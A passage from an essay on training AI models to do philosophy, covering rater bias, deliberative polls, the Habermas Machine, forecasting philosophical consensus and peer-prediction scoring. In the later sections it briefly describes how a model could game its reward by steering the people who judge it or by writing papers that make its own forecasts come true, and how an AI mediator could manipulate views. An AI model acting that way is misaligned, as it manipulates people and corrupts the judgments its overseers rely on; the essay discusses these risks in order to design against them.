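By 2025 the model was ahead on all six qualities. Its lead was largest on coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest on originality (3.8 against 3.6). Yet in interviews the same people had become more convinced that a model couldn't really do philosophy. One said that AI always works within a given framework and never questions it.

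A later version of the study called this mismatch "a failure of expectation calibration". Justin Weinberg, who runs Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, suggested in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) that the participants might have changed their standards after the fact. He also reported the researchers' kinder explanation, that the study had led people to think harder about what makes philosophy human.

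The ratings deserve some caution. Nine of the 16 raters were students when the study began, three of them undergraduates, and only four were professors. The professors who wrote the human answers may have drawn questions far from their own fields, and participants received 40 yuan a year, about six dollars, so the professors had little reason to produce their best work. The model also answered many questions that no professor did, so the two averages cover different sets of questions. The professors' average rose by 0.46 points over the study, slightly more than the model's final lead of 0.44, even though the same eleven people wrote the answers. If the choice of questions or the raters' mood can move the average that far, the lead isn't strong evidence that GPT-4.5 wrote better philosophy than a professor. Those factors less easily explain the model's own rise of 1.5 points.

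More demanding tests are under way. The philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley have organised a competition for essays written mainly by AI, with a deadline at the end of October 2026 (*AI Philosophy Competition*, 2026). Entrants could submit up to three essays and had to explain how they had produced each one. The judges, who include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne, are much more experienced than the raters in the Chinese study. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

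The competition can show how highly the judges rate the best AI essays, but it has no human essays to compare them with. The result will also partly measure the entrants' philosophical judgment, since someone who generates 200 essays and submits the best three has contributed a good deal of it. The explanations of method should help to separate the entrants' contribution from the AI's.

The Marc Sanders Foundation, which funds philosophy prizes, has set up something closer to a comparison. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026) describes two prizes in the philosophy of mind, each worth $20,000. The traditional prize bars help from AI, and a new one allows it. They share a deadline and an administrator, and authors entering the new prize must remove from their papers any sign of who they are or how they used AI. But anyone who reads an entry for the new prize still knows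 that a model may have helped. Mixing all the papers together and separating them by prize only after scoring would be a much better test. The foundation also relies on authors to report honestly which prize their paper qualifies for.

### Quality, familiarity or supposed authorship

Raters who recognise AI-written prose by its style may score it differently regardless of its content, even if the author's name is removed. In *AI for Philosophy*, David Strohmaier (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, describes recently reviewing a computer science paper that he thought was clearly AI-written. It had long chains of semicolons and dashes, and it emphasised trivial details while leaving important information to the appendices. Leaving important information to the appendices is a real defect in the writing. The dashes have no bearing on whether an argument works, but a reviewer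 may notice them first.

Some philosophers think authorship should affect how seriously we take a text. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that a respected colleague's effort in choosing the right words is evidence that the result deserves attention, while a model's text may reflect only someone's passive approval. That's a sensible consideration for a busy reader deciding what to read, but it doesn't help a rater who has to read the text anyway and judge its reasoning. During training, every answer comes from the model, so knowing who wrote them can't help a rater decide which of two answers is better, though it could make the rater less patient with both.

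Research on peer review suggests that an author's reputation can strongly affect how reviewers judge a paper. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper to hundreds of reviewers. Of those who saw only a little-known researcher's name on it, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only a Nobel laureate's. The order and framing experiments give little reason to assume that philosophers are less swayed by names than finance researchers are. One philosopher interviewed by Ye and colleagues said that people read published texts with more trust and charity because their authors have usually spent a long time on the problem. Such charity can lead readers to look for a hidden premise behind an obscure step in a famous book, when they might dismiss the same step in a chatbot's answer as a mistake.

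Familiarity can bias a rater for or against a position. A view that the rater learned in graduate school may seem more plausible than it should, while an argument that the rater has seen ten times this year may seem worse than it is. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one philosopher wrote that such papers often contain an interesting idea, but that about half seemed to argue that AI can't be a knower. The hundredth paper making that argument contributes less than the first, so journal editors are right to be tired of it. But a reward for good reasoning should give both papers the same score if they argue equally well, regardless of what the rater has read recently.

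Human texts and ratings are also becoming harder to identify. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) ran an AI detector on 11,954 philosophy papers published since 2021 and estimated the share of AI-generated philosophy at around 12% for 2026. The estimate depends on the detector and on how many false alarms one accepts, as Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) points out. Even so, an experiment that uses recent journal articles as its human examples is probably comparing AI text with a mixture of human and AI text.

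Referees may be using AI too. In Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, a doctoral student describes receiving suspicious feedback on a paper submitted to a well-known journal. A tired rater with 50 essays to score would be tempted to do the same. If philosophers paste the essays into a chatbot and submit its opinion, the developer is paying expert fees for a model's scores.

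### Designing the ratings

The safest judgments to collect from philosophers are specific assessments of reasoning. A developer could ask whether a particular premise is true, whether the conclusion follows, and whether a given objection has been answered, rather than whether two-boxing is right or how good an essay is overall. Verdicts on cases and theories make poor training targets for the same reason that an answer key for Newcomb's problem does, but they are worth recording because they show which side each rater is on.

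Developers who know which side each rater takes can correct for it. Suppose one-boxers give an essay for one-boxing 9 out of 10 and two-boxers give it 3, while both groups give a second essay 6. The averages are equal, but if the reward is the lower score, the first essay gets 3 and the second gets 6. A model can then do well only by making arguments that its opponents respect. However, it could learn to say nothing that anyone could object to, which would make it as bland and cowardly as philosophers found the models of 2024. Assigning the conclusion in advance and giving no marks to an essay that fails to defend it would remove the easiest way to do this.

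Specialists are the best at catching misreadings of the literature and objections answered decades ago, but they are also the most invested in the field's current assumptions. A panel could therefore include philosophers from neighbouring areas and some trained in other traditions, who will sometimes ask about a premise that all the specialists take for granted.

Raters should not see authors' names, but style can also reveal whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A developer can have every text rewritten in the same plain style and ask the original authors to check that their arguments are intact. To guard against AI use, human texts should be written before 2022 or under supervision, although raters may recognise older published work. After scoring each text, raters can guess whether a person or a machine wrote it. If human-written essays that raters took for AI score lower than those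 they recognised as human, supposed authorship may be affecting the marks. Weaker essays might also look more like AI, so a firmer test is to randomly label the same essays as human or AI. Different raters should see the same examples in different orders, and some should unknowingly score the same essay twice, a few weeks apart.

Finally, a developer can test raters by planting known errors in the essays they judge. An essay might misstate the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, attribute a view to someone who rejected it, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Ratings from people who miss many of these errors should get less weight, however distinguished those people are. Telling raters what they missed would also give them some of the quick, clear feedback that Jonathan Weinberg and his co-authors thought philosophers lacked.

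## What people would judge after deliberation

A philosopher's rating might change after a month of reading and arguing with opponents. A developer could therefore try to train a model on considered judgments, the ones people make with time, information and exposure to opposing arguments.

Considered judgments differ from a majority vote, which counts first reactions and considered judgments equally. They also don't require agreement, since one person can make a considered judgment alone and a group can deliberate for a month and remain split. Some philosophers define right answers in terms of an ideal observer, who knows everything relevant, has no biases and never gets tired. Developers can't consult this hypothetical observer, but they can collect considered judgments from real people.

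### Predicting slow judgments

Deliberative judgments take a long time to collect. If each of the 50,000 comparisons behind InstructGPT had taken a rater a week, the job would have needed almost a thousand years of work. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting only a few slow judgments and many fast ones, then training a model to predict the slow from the fast.

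In philosophy, thousands of readers might rate essays after two minutes, and a hundred of them might rate some of the same essays again after studying them for a week. Suppose essays built around a vivid example start at 8 out of 10 and drop to 5, while drier essays start at 5 and stay there. A model that learns this pattern can estimate the one-week rating of an essay that nobody has studied for that long, and the estimate can serve as the reward for training another model. The method will work poorly when readers change their minds for a reason specific to one argument, such as a word that changes its meaning halfway through, because the two-minute ratings don't reflect that reason.

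Evans and colleagues tested the idea on questions with known answers, but they aimed to predict what each person would say rather than what was true. Some questions asked for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others asked whether a politician's statement was true, and participants could search the web for those. Participants gave a probability within 15 or 30 seconds and then had two chances to revise it, with a total of about four minutes for an estimate and eight for a political statement. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, then hid most of the slow judgments from their algorithms. In the hardest version, the algorithms had slow judgments for only 3% of the cases.

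The table gives the average squared error in predicting slow judgments, so lower is better.

| Method of prediction | Estimates, all slow judgments available | Estimates, 3% available | Politics, all available | Politics, 3% available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on people's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Assume everyone gives the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

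The regression was among the best methods, but when few slow judgments were available it reduced the error by only 17% on estimates and 7% on politics. It also ignored the wording of the question, so it had no information about new questions. The last row shows that this signal measures what people would judge, which can differ from the truth. Even people's slow answers were often unsure or wrong, so a model that knew the truth and assumed people would find it would have predicted those answers badly.

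Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was poorly suited to testing the algorithms. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and with fewer than 2,500 questions of each type, the algorithms had little chance to learn from the wording. Today's language models would probably learn much more from it. The similarity of fast and slow judgments is harder to fix, because people would have to think for longer, which costs more. The researchers recommended tasks where a little more work gives a slightly better answer, but progress in philosophy is often less gradual. Someone can read about free will for a month without changing their view, then change it because of one objection.

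They also asked researchers to rate how useful they found machine-learning papers, a task much closer to rating philosophy, but too few people volunteered. Ought, the organisation that ran the project with Oxford researchers, has discontinued the app that collected the data. Some of the closest later work comes from research on group discussion, a field where researchers had already measured for decades how deliberation changes people's minds.

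### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question a panel of experts and take the survey again.

*America in One Room* brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports large changes in their policy attitudes. According to Stanford News (2021), Democrats and Republicans started extremely far apart on 26 of 49 proposals and had moved closer on 22 of those 26 by the end. A control group of 844 people who stayed at home changed little. But PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site, says that people eventually went back to their old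 views. It isn't obvious whether a developer who wanted these voters' considered judgments should use their answers from the end of the weekend or the views they settled on later.

The changes could come from learning, a wish to fit in, or the way the organisers ran the event. Any of these could bring two parties closer together.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of conformity in a larger set of polls. If everyone just drifts toward the average, the people most in favour at the start will still be the most in favour at the end, whereas if people reconsider individually, some will change places. The study measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of participants who kept their order minus the share who swapped. A value of 1 means that nobody swapped. In a poll about the metaverse with 6,342 participants from 32 countries, the median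 τ was 0.248, compared with 0.296 for a control group that only answered the survey twice. Deliberation lowered τ on 69 of 71 questions.

This effect is very consistent but small. About 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% without it. Most of the reordering happened even without discussion, which suggests that many of these opinions weren't firm to begin with. Better evidence against simple conformity is that opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions after deliberation, but on only two in the control group.

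Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, of which roughly half found that deliberation increases polarization and half found that it reduces it. Much depends on who takes part. Like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other, an effect that *On a danger of deliberative democracy* calls group polarization. A panel made up entirely of two-boxers on Newcomb's problem might deliberate and become more confident in two-boxing, whether or not it is right.

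Some evidence suggests that people learn during deliberation. In a third event, Goyal and colleagues had a language model score 6,232 statements from small-group discussions. Where a group's discussion favoured a proposal, opinions moved further toward it if speakers had justified their claims, while the novelty of what they said made no detectable difference. However, a statement scored highly for justification if it included "examples or anecdotes", and a good anecdote can persuade people without supporting the conclusion. The analysis was also observational, so people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already convinced them. In a review of research on deliberation, Marina Lindell notes that people who know less tend to change their opinions more. Learning could explain this, but so could deference, since people who know little have more reason to defer to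 others. Researchers could test for learning more cleanly by adding a bad argument to the discussion and checking whether groups reject it more often than people thinking alone.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built an AI system, the Habermas Machine, with a much larger role than the moderator in most deliberative polls, who mainly keeps order. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it on 5,734 people in the UK.

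In a group of about five, each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A reward model then uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose a winner. The members write critiques of the winning statement, and the system produces a revised one in the same way. A round takes about 15 minutes.

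The reward model replaces a person's judgment with a prediction, which is similar to what Evans and colleagues wanted. Its training mattered more than its size. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a small, dated model trained on participants' rankings outperformed a much larger general-purpose one. But the model predicts judgments that people make in minutes about whether they endorse a statement, which are different from considered judgments about whether the statement is true.

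Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators could earn a bonus for winning but weren't professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and in the first of three main experiments the share of unanimous groups went from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. So something about the mediation brought people together, beyond their learning what others thought and why. Human mediators seem to have had a similar effect in the rounds they won, so the cause may be a well-written compromise more than anything specific to AI.

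The researchers looked for signs that the machine was influencing people's views and found no significant link between the side its statements favored and the side groups moved toward. But their measure of a text's position had a correlation of only 0.64 with the writers' own ratings of their position, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, in which separate groups tended to move in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Separate groups should move the same way if good arguments were changing minds, but also if the machine was influencing them, because every group had the same one. Giving some groups a different mediator would help tell these explanations apart.

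Another problem is that the system optimizes for endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't make consensus the goal of deliberation. The objection is especially strong in philosophy. A statement on Newcomb's problem that both sides endorse would probably say that each has a point, which they knew already. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that seeking endorsement from large groups might produce "short, bland statements", and that the original system didn't check whether the opinions it combined were well informed.

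*Habermolt* (2026) takes the idea further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people's time to read and write is now the bottleneck. A representative has to predict how someone would respond to arguments they have never heard. This is the same problem as predicting slow judgments, except that people are less likely to notice mistakes.

### Carlsmith's human-like philosophy

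All of this treats considered judgments as a substitute for the truth. In his January 2026 essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith gives a reason to want such judgments even on questions that may have no true answer.

Much of philosophy, on this account, consists of extending concepts to new cases. We know how to apply words such as "knowledge" and "wrong" to familiar situations. Philosophers propose a principle that fits those situations, test it on strange ones, and revise the principle or their judgments when the two conflict. They call the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. AI systems will have to extend our concepts constantly, because they will face situations that people never have. Carlsmith gives the moral acceptability of using pigs in medical experiments as an example of an open case. There may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this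 question, but we may still care that an AI extends them the way we would. Carlsmith therefore speaks of "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy. Teaching philosophy to an AI might then be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from its disposition to actually do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, since a superintelligence would know how people would extend their ethics, so he regards disposition as the main challenge. Training a model to predict slow judgments doesn't ensure this disposition. The model could predict perfectly that people would come to regard a sales tactic as manipulative, then use the tactic anyway. To shape its disposition, developers have to reward how it reasons and acts in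 its own decisions. Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of people applying a concept to a new case that they actually face, which academic papers seldom contain.

If Carlsmith is right that some answers in philosophy depend on how humans reflect, then people's considered judgments partly determine those answers. They are only evidence about answers that are objective. Considered judgments are therefore a more reliable guide for some kinds of ethics than for a question such as whether a copy of a person would be conscious. Either way, a weekend or even a month of reflection may not be enough.

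### Whose reflection, and who guides it

Different people may reach different conclusions after reflection. Carlsmith accepts this and compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to "aligned to whom?", which anyone trying to align an AI has to answer anyway. Dai, commenting on the essay, sees the choice as either imposing one's own philosophical tradition on everyone or having AI somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, perhaps as a compromise, and finds none of these options acceptable. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because if a Kantian and a utilitarian each reflect for a year, the average of their views may be one that neither would accept after any amount of thought. A model could predict each camp's considered judgment separately and report both, which seems the most honest approach, but the developer still wouldn't know which of two essays to reward when the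 camps disagree.

The same person might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first. The order of cases influenced philosophers' verdicts even when researchers encouraged them to reflect, and people who deliberate also consider many arguments in some order. A developer could measure the effect by giving half the participants the case for taking two boxes first and the other half the case for taking one. If 60% of the first half and 40% of the second favoured two boxes a week later, the order would have decided the answer for at least a fifth of the participants, and those people would have no single considered judgment to predict. It would be encouraging if the gap shrank as people deliberated for longer.

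An AI that helps people deliberate could also steer them, since chatbots have moved people's moral views in either direction. Carlsmith describes an AI that can predict that people will give answer A if it presents a question one way and answer B if it presents it another way. Asking them which presentation is fair doesn't resolve this, because the AI has to choose how to present that question too. Tessler and colleagues (2026) raise a milder version of the worry, warning that one-on-one AI coaching brings added risks of manipulation.

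Training makes this worse. If a developer rewards a model when people endorse its answers after a week's deliberation, and the same model writes the briefing materials, the model can raise its score by influencing the people instead of improving the answers. At a minimum, the people who give these judgments should work from materials the model did not help write. If an AI has to moderate, the developer can run trial discussions with consenting participants and secretly instruct some of the moderators to favour one side. If those groups reliably end up on the moderator's side, even after hearing the best arguments against it, their judgments are a poor guide to what they would have concluded on their own.

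## Predicting what philosophers will later agree on

Philosophers also deliberate as a profession, publishing arguments and replying to them over decades. If this process tends to find the truth, a developer could train a model to predict the conclusions it will reach. The target would be the whole field's opinion in, say, 2050, instead of a few volunteers' judgments after a week.

### Scoring a forecast of opinion

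In the simplest version, the model predicts what share of a defined group of experts will hold each view on a set date. On that date, researchers survey the group and the developer scores the forecast. The other version is backtesting, a term from finance, where traders test strategies on old market data. The developer trains a model only on texts from before a past date and has it predict later opinion. The developer can score the prediction immediately because the later opinion is already on record.

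Both versions need a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it really expects. One such rule sets the penalty as the sum of the squared differences between the forecast shares and the actual shares. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a view's share being 34% or 42%. If it forecasts x%, its expected penalty for that view is (x − 38)² + 16, which is lowest at x = 38, the average of the two shares.

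The PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020 both asked whether aesthetic value is objective or subjective. The table compares the answers from similarly ranked departments with three invented forecasts that a model might have made in 2009.

| | Objective | Subjective | Other | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey result, 2009 | 41.0% | 34.5% | 24.5% | |
| Survey result, 2020 | 37.8% | 38.1% | 24.1% | |
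| Forecast: no change | 41.0% | 34.5% | 24.5% | 23.4 |
| Forecast: shift toward "subjective" | 39% | 37% | 24% | 2.7 |
| Forecast: the leading view grows | 46% | 31% | 23% | 118.9 |

The second forecast scores much better, but that might be luck. These departments supplied 931 respondents in 2009 and 648 in 2020, and two random samples of those sizes would often differ by two or three points by chance. A developer would need many questions to tell whether a forecaster was good or only lucky.

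### How much opinion moved

The 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several answers, which lowered the share of people choosing exactly one. PhilPapers therefore compares the surveys by relative strength, which is an answer's percentage minus the average percentage for all the named answers to that question. The change in an answer's relative strength is called its swing. For example, support for non-classical logic rose by only 1.6 points, from 15.4% to 17.0%, but support for classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8%. The gap narrowed by 13.4 points, so the swing toward non-classical logic was half of that, or 6.7 points.

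That was one of the largest swings. On more than half of the questions, no answer gained or lost as much as two points in 11 years. On Newcomb's problem, opinion swung half a point toward taking two boxes. If the two-boxers' lead kept growing at that rate, they would need more than 300 years to make up 90% of those who take a side.

Some of the change between the surveys came from philosophers changing their minds, and some from changes in who answered. Researchers can roughly separate the two because some philosophers took both surveys.

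| Answer | Swing at comparable departments | Swing among people who answered twice |
|---|---|---|
| The standard for knowing something is the same in every context | −7.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-classical logic | +6.7 | +4.8 |
| One can judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it | +4.4 | 0 |
| Some knowledge doesn't depend on experience | +4.3 | −1.5 |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | +3.4 | −1.5 |
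| Don't divert the trolley | +3.1 | +5.9 |

Much of the movement in the first two rows seems to come from people changing their minds. On aesthetic value, however, the people who answered twice moved slightly toward "objective" while the departments moved toward "subjective". A model that predicted the departments' shift would have been rewarded for predicting who would be hired, who would retire and who would respond to the survey. Most swings among the people who answered twice were under two points.

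Newcomers can respond to good arguments too, since they form their views as students. But it is better evidence of an argument's force when philosophers change their minds, especially if they had publicly defended the other side.

### Whether later consensus tracks the truth

The case for this training signal depends on four claims: philosophers eventually agree on many questions, they agree mainly because of arguments and evidence, the arguments that prevail over time are usually the better ones, and a model can't predict the outcome well without assessing the arguments itself. If all four are true, a model that gets better at forecasting also gets better at philosophy.

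The surveys give little reason to expect opinion to settle. Chalmers (2015), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophy has made much less progress than the hard sciences, measured by convergence to the truth on the big questions. But surveys leave out the questions that philosophers no longer work on. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, gives physics, chemistry, economics and psychology as examples of fields that grew out of philosophy once people found a way to study their subjects separately.

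One philosophical question that scientists later tested is whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight on first being able to see. William Molyneux put the question to John Locke more than 300 years ago. Locke thought not, while Leibniz thought that the person could work it out if told which two shapes were there. In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011), Richard Held and colleagues tested five children in India who had gained sight through surgery. At first the children did little better than chance at matching objects they saw to ones they had felt, though they improved within days. This supports Locke's answer, although how clearly the children saw at first is debatable.

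A backtest could therefore score Locke and Leibniz against an experimental result rather than opinion. But philosophers hadn't already reached a consensus that the experiment could confirm. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. On that description, questions leave philosophy when someone finds a method for answering them, so the ones that left are a poor guide to what will happen to the remaining ones.

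Ruthenis also takes lasting disagreement as a sign that none of the proposed answers is right. If so, forecasting has another problem, because a survey offers a fixed list of answers and a model gets no credit for thinking of one that isn't on it.

The reception of Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper is the best evidence that arguments change opinion. Many philosophers had analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. Such beliefs don't seem to be knowledge. Gettier was little known and the paper was three pages long, so prestige can hardly explain why so many philosophers gave up the analysis.

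Even this consensus is incomplete. In the 2020 survey, 21% of those asked still accepted or leaned toward the justified-true-belief analysis, though some may understand "justified" in a way that rules out the lucky cases. Another 29% favoured a different analysis, and 28% thought no analysis was possible. Most philosophers were persuaded by Gettier's paper that the theory had failed, but they still don't agree on what knowledge is.

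Logical positivism is a test case for whether the better arguments prevail in philosophy. The positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or experience could verify it. Critics objected that this principle meets neither condition, and by the 1960s few philosophers defended it. A. J. Ayer, who had made the view famous in English in 1936, later conceded that nearly all of it was false. This looks like progress, but philosophers can agree that a theory is false while disagreeing about why. In one of the most celebrated attacks on positivism, W. V. Quine argued in 1951 against the distinction between truths of definition and truths of fact, yet 62% of philosophers in 2020 accepted that distinction.

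The example also shows how much a model's score depends on when the developer checks its predictions. A model trained on texts up to 1925 might have scored well in 1940 for predicting that positivism would spread, and in 1970 for predicting that it would collapse.

Using positivism as evidence is also circular. We count its fall as a success because we share the opinion that replaced it. Carlsmith accepts that one can learn how philosophical thinking changes and where consensus forms, but treats whether the consensus is right as a separate question. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about agreement among AI systems, and suggests training several differently and trusting them where they converge, on the expectation that systems getting at the truth would agree. That is reasonable if the systems are independent, but current models learn from much the same texts.

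### Models that stop at a past date

New surveys would supply examples too slowly. The two PhilPapers surveys were 11 years apart and shared 30 questions. Backtesting on past debates could supply far more examples, but a current model has already read how those debates turned out. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't work reliably, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model playing a philosopher of 1930 could appear to foresee an objection to positivism that it had read.

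Researchers have therefore begun training models from scratch on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English writing from before 1931. It mentions that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed testing whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did. One could similarly test whether talkie, given the positivists' principle, would find the objections that later led philosophers to reject it. The 1931 cutoff suits this test because the Vienna Circle, the group at the centre of the positivist movement, published its manifesto in 1929. But the manifesto was in German, and talkie was trained mostly on English.

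The model can also produce some details of later events, such as the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, probably because its training data included misdated documents or old books with modern introductions. The developers also used a current Claude model to grade its conversation during training, which may have given it some modern habits. Its forecasts aren't impressive. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels.

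Leaks are hard to detect. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 historical events, where a correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests a leak. This only works if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, because otherwise it may fail the later questions from general ignorance. Another check is whether the model's surprise, which is higher when it gives a text lower probability, rises for descriptions of later events. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a Classical Chinese model, found that such a rise doesn't identify the cutoff, because surprise relative to a modern model rose by 9% even in a model whose training collection contained the test text.

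Models trained only on historical text are also much weaker writers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. The historical models did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write answers. For now, a developer must choose between a modern model that may already know the outcome and a historical one that may not understand the argument.

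### Forecasting fashion

The closest thing to a full backtest comes from astronomy. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had several systems generate research questions from papers published by the end of 2020, then checked how papers from 2021 to 2026 treated them. Later papers engaged with 96% of the questions from a language model prompted directly, compared with 73% of those from random templates, but they answered only 15% of the language model's questions, compared with 11% of the templates'. They answered 39% of the questions from methods that started from the structure of the earlier evidence, and overturned an underlying premise in 13% of cases, compared with none for the language model alone.

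Mao calls the language model's performance "memorized relevance without specific foresight". The model could predict which subjects astronomers would keep discussing, but not which questions they were about to resolve. Predicting that philosophers will write more about AI consciousness is similarly easy, and doesn't show whether AI systems are conscious.

Even the grading was unreliable. Two people who labelled the outcomes independently agreed at only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels from leading models agreed with each other at 0.60, which would have made the labels look much more reliable than they were. Deciding whether later philosophers "answered" a question would probably be even harder. Mao has also fixed a set of 200 questions to score against papers from 2027 to 2030, so no system can have read the results in advance.

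Forecasting may not require assessing arguments, because philosophers' views can also follow fashion. In the PhilPapers data, many of the views that gained most from turnover were more popular with younger philosophers. A forecaster could poll graduate students and predict that the profession will come to share their views, without reading any arguments. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes language models as primarily retrospective, because their outputs reflect the views in their training texts. A model that learned hiring trends could make better forecasts without getting better at philosophy.

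Developers could reduce this problem by rewarding a model only when it beats a simple forecast based on age and past trends. They could also score it on predicting which opponents of a view will change their minds, so that turnover doesn't affect the score. Neither measure would completely remove the influence of fashion, since people also change their minds to keep up with their colleagues.

The assumption behind this target, that later views are better, is unusually plain in a related project, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used historical texts and 19 measured dimensions of value to build models representing the values of each century from the 13th to the 21st. One of the project's tests, presented as a measure of progress, gives an AI system more credit for values closer to those of later centuries. The test would reward a system for adopting a later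 century's values early even if those values were worse. The century models were adapted from Llama 3, so even the earliest had already learned from recent writing. In the first results, which the researchers call exploratory, extending the latest trend never gave the best score.

### Predictions that come true because of the predictor

ProgressGym includes another test in which the simulated humans learn from the AI's outputs, so the AI can change the values it is trying to predict. A similar problem may already exist in philosophy, because AI probably writes some of the papers that future philosophers will learn from.

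A proper scoring rule doesn't protect against this. In the earlier example, a view's share could turn out to be either 34% or 42%, and this uncertainty gave even an honest forecast an expected penalty of 16. If the model could also write papers that made 42% certain, it could honestly forecast 42% and have no penalty. The rule therefore rewards the model for making opinion predictable, and opinion is most predictable when everyone agrees. The developer would need to keep the forecasting model from writing or advising on the same questions, but other models trained on similar texts might still push opinion in the same direction.

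### Paying for honest answers

Peer prediction avoids the long wait by scoring each person against what other people say now. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Suppose two raters read the same argument and each reports whether it seems sound. The organiser assumes that half of such arguments are sound and that each rater's impression is independently right 80% of the time. If one rater finds the argument sound, the other has a 68% chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) of finding it sound too. If the first finds it unsound, the chance that the other finds it sound is 32%.

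The organiser turns each rater's report into the matching forecast of the other's report, and pays 1 minus the squared error.

| A rater who finds the argument sound | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Says "sound", while the other rater is honest | 0.78 |
| Says "unsound", while the other rater is honest | 0.65 |
| Says "sound", while both always say "sound" | 0.90 |

A rater earns more by being honest if the other rater is honest. But the last row shows that two raters can earn even more by calling everything sound without reading it, so the organiser also has to discourage collusion. The payments also don't depend on whether the raters' impressions are about soundness. If both raters sincerely mistake confident prose for good reasoning, they earn exactly the same amount.

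The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), doesn't require the organiser to know such probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so answers that are more common than people predicted score well.

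If 40% of a group take one box in Newcomb's problem but the average prediction was 30%, one-boxers score ln(40/30), or about +0.29, and two-boxers score ln(60/70), or about −0.15. Each person also gets a score for the accuracy of their predictions, which is 0 for someone who predicted the 40–60 split exactly and about −0.02 for someone who predicted 30–70.

People's own opinions give them some evidence about what others think. One-boxers will usually expect more one-boxing than two-boxers do, so they should expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common it is. Reporting their real view therefore gives them the best expected score, provided that the group is large, the others are honest and everyone starts from similar background expectations.

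The scores don't show which choice is rational. If the same group had predicted an even split, two-boxers would have earned about +0.18 and one-boxers −0.22, without any change in people's views or arguments. "Truth" in the method's name refers to people truthfully reporting what they think.

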